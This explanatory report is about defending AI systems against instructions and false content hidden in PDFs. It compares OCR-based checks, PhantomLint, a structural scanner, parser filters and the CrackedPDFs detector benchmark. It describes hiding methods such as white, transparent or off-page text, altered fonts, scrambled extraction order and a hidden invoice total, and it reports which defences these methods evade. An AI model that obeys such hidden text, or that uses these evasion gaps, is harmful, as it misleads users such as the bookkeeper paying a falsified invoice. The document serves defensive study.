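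| Clear print with a hidden sentence | 8 | 12 | 20 | 12 |

Scattered errors rarely fall next to each other. If OCR has a 5% chance of misreading each word, independently of the others, the expected number of runs of four misread words is 397 × 0.05⁴, or about 0.0025. A rule that flags four unmatched words in a row would flag about one in 400 pages with no hidden text. At an error rate of 2%, it would flag about one in 16,000. The hidden sentence has 12 unmatched words in a row, far above the threshold.

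Real OCR errors are not independent, though. A stain, a formula or a name in another alphabet can cause errors in several neighbouring words, so the rule would raise more false alarms than calculated here.

It would also miss short insertions, such as the hidden total of €4,810 and the altered code in Liu and Ming's question trials, which are each a single word. The software could flag every unmatched number, but if OCR misreads 2% of numbers, a page with ten numbers would have an 18% chance of a false alarm. Enlarging the area around each unmatched number and running OCR again should resolve some of these cases.

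### PhantomLint

Murray's tool, PhantomLint, saves time by looking for possible instructions first. It divides a document into blocks of text and uses a small language model to compare the meaning of short stretches of each block with ten typical phrases. If it finds a match, it renders the smallest rectangle that contains the block, runs OCR on it and lists the extracted words that are missing from the OCR output. It reports a hidden instruction where the missing words overlap with the stretch that matched.

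| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test files using different hiding methods | 26 | All 26 detected |
| Real documents with hidden instructions | 113 | All 113 detected |
| Real documents with visible instructions | 6 | No alarms |
| Papers accepted at ICML 2025 | 3,257 | 3 false alarms (0.092%) |

The real documents were mostly CVs and preprints. Murray counted a detection if the tool flagged any part of the hidden instruction.

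Murray found most of these documents by searching the web for phrases known from hidden instructions, and some of those phrases are on the tool's list. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that OCR can expose text hidden in many ways, but weak evidence that the tool would recognize unfamiliar wording.

Murray chose the ICML papers because the organizers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, but the tool found none. The authors may have removed the instructions by then, or the tool may have missed them.

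OCR failures caused all three false alarms. Two involved letters outside the English alphabet, and the third a long passage in very small print. The false alarm rate is low partly because the tool runs OCR only on text that resembles an instruction. Comparing every word on every page would give OCR errors many more chances to cause false alarms.

The same shortcut makes PhantomLint miss most false-content injections. A hidden job title or invoice total doesn't look like an instruction, so the tool never checks whether it is visible.

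OCR can also be too sensitive. Murray found that Tesseract, the open-source OCR program that PhantomLint uses, could read almost-white text on a white page. PhantomLint would then have counted this text as visible even though no person could see it. To prevent this, PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole set. That is fast enough for a conference with weeks to check its submissions, but too slow for someone waiting for a chatbot to answer.

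### A faster check of the file's structure

Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that examines the drawing commands and fonts in a PDF without rendering the page. It flags structures that can make the extracted text differ from what the page shows, such as unpainted text, switched-off layers, replacement text and fonts without a character table.

On a collection of 4,722 academic papers, the scanner took less than 0.3 seconds per file on average, while rendering the pages and running OCR took over 20 seconds per file on the same computer. For the whole collection, that is about 24 minutes compared with 26 hours.

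The scanner flags some structures with high confidence because they directly change the extracted text or closely match a known extraction gap. The table shows how often it raised any alarm, and how often a high-confidence one, on the academic papers and on 5,000 PDFs from the web. Liu and Ming treat both collections as harmless.

| Structure | Web, any alarm | Web, high confidence | Papers, any alarm | Papers, high confidence |
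|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.28% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| Ambiguous reading order | 1.53% | 0.00% | 3.08% | 0.00% |
| Missing font data | 0.24% | 0.24% | 6.81% | 6.81% |

Alarms for hidden text were rare, so a person could check them all. Font alarms are a bigger problem because about 320 files, 6.81% of the papers, triggered one. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these files, and all were harmless. A sample that small can't rule out a few malicious files among the rest, but it does mean a service shouldn't block a paper because of a font alarm.

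The scanner detected all 25 extraction gaps, but Liu and Ming had written its rules for those gaps and tested each rule on the matching sample file. It flagged five of seven samples from someone else's toolkit. The two it missed hid text in the file's metadata and in zero-width characters, which its rules were not meant to cover.

The academics who reviewed the study for a security conference also noted that the rules are rigid, so a service can't adjust them to accept more missed attacks in return for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

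Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a closer look. At most about 10% of the academic papers triggered any rule. If a service ran the slower comparison only on those papers, the average time per paper would fall from 20 seconds to about 2.3. But a file that hides text in a way the rules don't cover would never get the slower comparison.

### Filters in existing products

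Some PDF software already tries to remove hidden text. The feature list for OpenDataLoader, an open-source program that converts PDFs for AI applications, includes filtering of hidden text, off-page content and invisible layers. Liu and Ming tested its default settings on the 11 gaps that hide text. The settings stopped three, which used tiny text, text of zero height and switched-off layers. The other eight got through, including white text, fully transparent text and text placed off the page. A newer version may do better, but the test shows that users can't rely on a feature list without trying the software on sample files.

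Kimi's filter often caught hidden paragraphs but missed short insertions beside a visible answer. Liu and Ming attribute these misses to filtering whole chunks of text. To catch an altered invoice total, a filter has to check individual words and digits.

*Ultraviolet* (2026), by the software company OneOffTech, describes a smaller test of 13 parser configurations on a single PDF. Only one, from the commercial parser LLMWhisperer, kept out all seven kinds of invisible or disguised text. Two versions of another parser, LiteParse, ran OCR but still passed on white and transparent text. They may have added the OCR result to the text layer instead of using it to check that layer.

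### What a detector loses when it sees only extracted text

Many services look for planted instructions after extracting the text, when information about its colour, position and visibility may be gone. For example, a sentence about office policy could be a normal part of a memo, and the strongest reason to suspect it may be that it was written in white.

To study this, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, built a benchmark of 29,322 one-page PDFs from 4,983 base documents, such as invoices, forms and course handouts. Of the PDFs, 9,774 have a hidden instruction and 19,548 are clean. The clean files include harmless variants of the same documents, which make it harder for a detector to succeed by recognizing a template.

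The researchers tested several detectors on 2,919 files kept out of training. They report the *F1 score*, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged files that contain an attack) and *recall* (the share of attacks that the detector flags), and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Detector | Information used | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression | File structure | 0.502 |
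| Hand-written rules | Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| XGBoost | File structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid detector | Structure and text | 0.960 |

PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, found only 25.2% of the hidden instructions. Its scores imply a precision of about 86%, so most of its alarms were correct. The two trained detectors that used only structure did not do well either, but combining structure with text worked much better.

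The difference between PromptGuard and the hybrid detector probably exaggerates the value of the lost information, because the researchers trained the hybrid on more than 23,000 files from the same benchmark, while PromptGuard is a general-purpose tool. A fairer comparison would use a text-only detector trained on the same files. The researchers did train one, and it scored perfectly, but it relied partly on markers that their own software had put around the hidden instructions. They removed these markers from the hybrid's text.

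The hybrid missed only 2 of the 973 attacks in the test, but it also flagged 78 of the 1,946 clean files, or 4%. A third of the test files contained attacks, a far higher share than most companies would receive. If 10 of a company's 10,000 files contained an attack, a detector with the same error rates would flag about 410 files, and 400 of those would be clean. The paper's other figures imply that nearly all of the 78 false alarms were on the harmless variants, so ordinary files might cause fewer false alarms.

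An F1 score of 0.960 on this benchmark does not show how well the detector would perform on real attacks. One program generated all the clean documents from 14 templates, and the researchers' own software inserted all the attacks. They did not test scans, real-world PDFs or attackers who adapt to the detector. When they tested the hybrid on kinds of attack left out of its training, it did well on several but failed on acrostics, in which the first letters spell out a message. Given an attacked file and its harmless variant, it ranked the attacked one as more suspicious only 42.4% of the time, worse than guessing.

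### Where a comparison fails

A PDF's text layer can contain the same words as the page, but in a different order. *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification* (2025) scrambled the order in which characters were extracted from PDFs without changing how the pages looked. This made a detector mistake AI-generated text for human writing. A comparison that only checks which characters or words are present would find nothing missing.

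Matching words by position doesn't catch text extracted in the wrong order. Suppose an invoice shows €500 as paid and €1,840 as due, but the extractor returns the two amounts in the opposite order. Each number is visible where the file places it, so the comparison confirms both, but the model reads that €500 is due. The software also has to check that words next to each other in the extracted text are next to each other on the page.

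Wermelinger suggests avoiding the problem by ignoring the text order in the file and rebuilding it from the position of each character. He rates this as fast and moderately costly to develop, and rendering with OCR as very slow and very costly. But the order of text in columns and tables can be ambiguous even on pages no one has tampered with, so a rebuilt order may also be wrong.

A structural rule against unpainted text would flag a large share of legitimate scans, because their OCR layers are invisible by design. Comparing the text layer with the page image works better for scans, because the words in the OCR layer also appear in the image. But old OCR layers contain mistakes. If the old OCR and the new OCR each misread a different 2% of the words, about 4% won't match.

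Some legitimate text, such as a picture description for screen readers, is not visible on the page. The result of the comparison also depends on how sharply the software renders the page, so a footer in 4-point type could count as hidden in one system and visible in another.

If the footer is legible, comparing the two views correctly shows no difference. Defending against this attack requires judging what the words mean or limiting what the assistant can do after reading them.

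### What to do with text that doesn't match

A service can discard the text layer of every file, keep only the text that the page image confirms, or flag suspicious files for a person to review. These policies differ most in what happens when the comparison misses something.

| Policy | If the comparison misses hidden text | Cost to honest files |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the text layer | No effect, because no comparison is needed | OCR errors, larger files, lost accessibility features |
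| Keep only confirmed text | The missed text reaches the model | Some visible words go missing or come from OCR |
| Flag the file for a person | The whole text layer reaches the model | Delays and staff time |

*Sanitizing PDFs*, part of the guide to the PDF programming library pikepdf, recommends discarding the text layer if a file should contain only what a human can see. The program OCRmyPDF does this by turning every page into an image and adding a new text layer from OCR. This also removes hidden text, text off the page, scripts and attached files. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) also favour reading the rendered page when security matters. In tests on six AI platforms, they used altered fonts to make the extracted text differ from the page, and found that most systems relying on extraction were vulnerable while those using OCR were robust.

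According to OCRmyPDF's *Advanced features*, the usual way of rebuilding a file keeps its web links, whose addresses may not be visible on the page, but another setting removes them. A gentler "redo" mode removes invisible text and keeps visible text. It can't detect text that someone drew and then painted over, so it can't be relied on to remove everything hidden.

The new text is only as accurate as the OCR. A developer can send page images instead, but models also make mistakes with account numbers and other exact strings.

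**Keeping only confirmed text** preserves the exact characters from the text layer wherever OCR agrees with them. An account number that is identical in both is more trustworthy than one from OCR alone. On the 400-word page, the software would remove the 12 hidden words but also the 8 visible words that OCR misread. It could replace those 8 with the OCR readings, which are often close enough for ordinary words.

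The software should require an exact match for numbers, even if it accepts words that differ by one character to allow for OCR errors. Under the looser rule, an extracted total of €1,340 would count as confirmed by a visible €1,840. The software should also mark any disagreement between numbers, so that the model doesn't present an uncertain amount as fact.

Wermelinger describes a related method that removes any content that doesn't affect how the page looks. This avoids OCR errors, but it can't catch text whose font displays one word when the extracted text contains another, because removing that text would change the page's appearance.

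Flagging a file for human review suits documents where a mistake would have serious consequences, as long as the number of alarms stays manageable. If a conference received 24,661 papers, as ICML did in 2026, people would have to check about 1,680 files at Liu and Ming's rate of font alarms. PhantomLint would falsely flag about 23, but it would miss planted facts. The person checking a file also needs to see the unmatched text highlighted, because the page looks normal. They shouldn't assume that the author hid the text, since conference organizers hide text in papers too.

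For the bookkeeper's invoices, discarding the text layer is the safest default because it doesn't depend on detecting every hiding method. Comparing the two views is still useful as a warning. If it reveals €4,810 in white text on an invoice for €1,840, the bookkeeper should call the supplier before paying, using a phone number that didn't come from the invoice.
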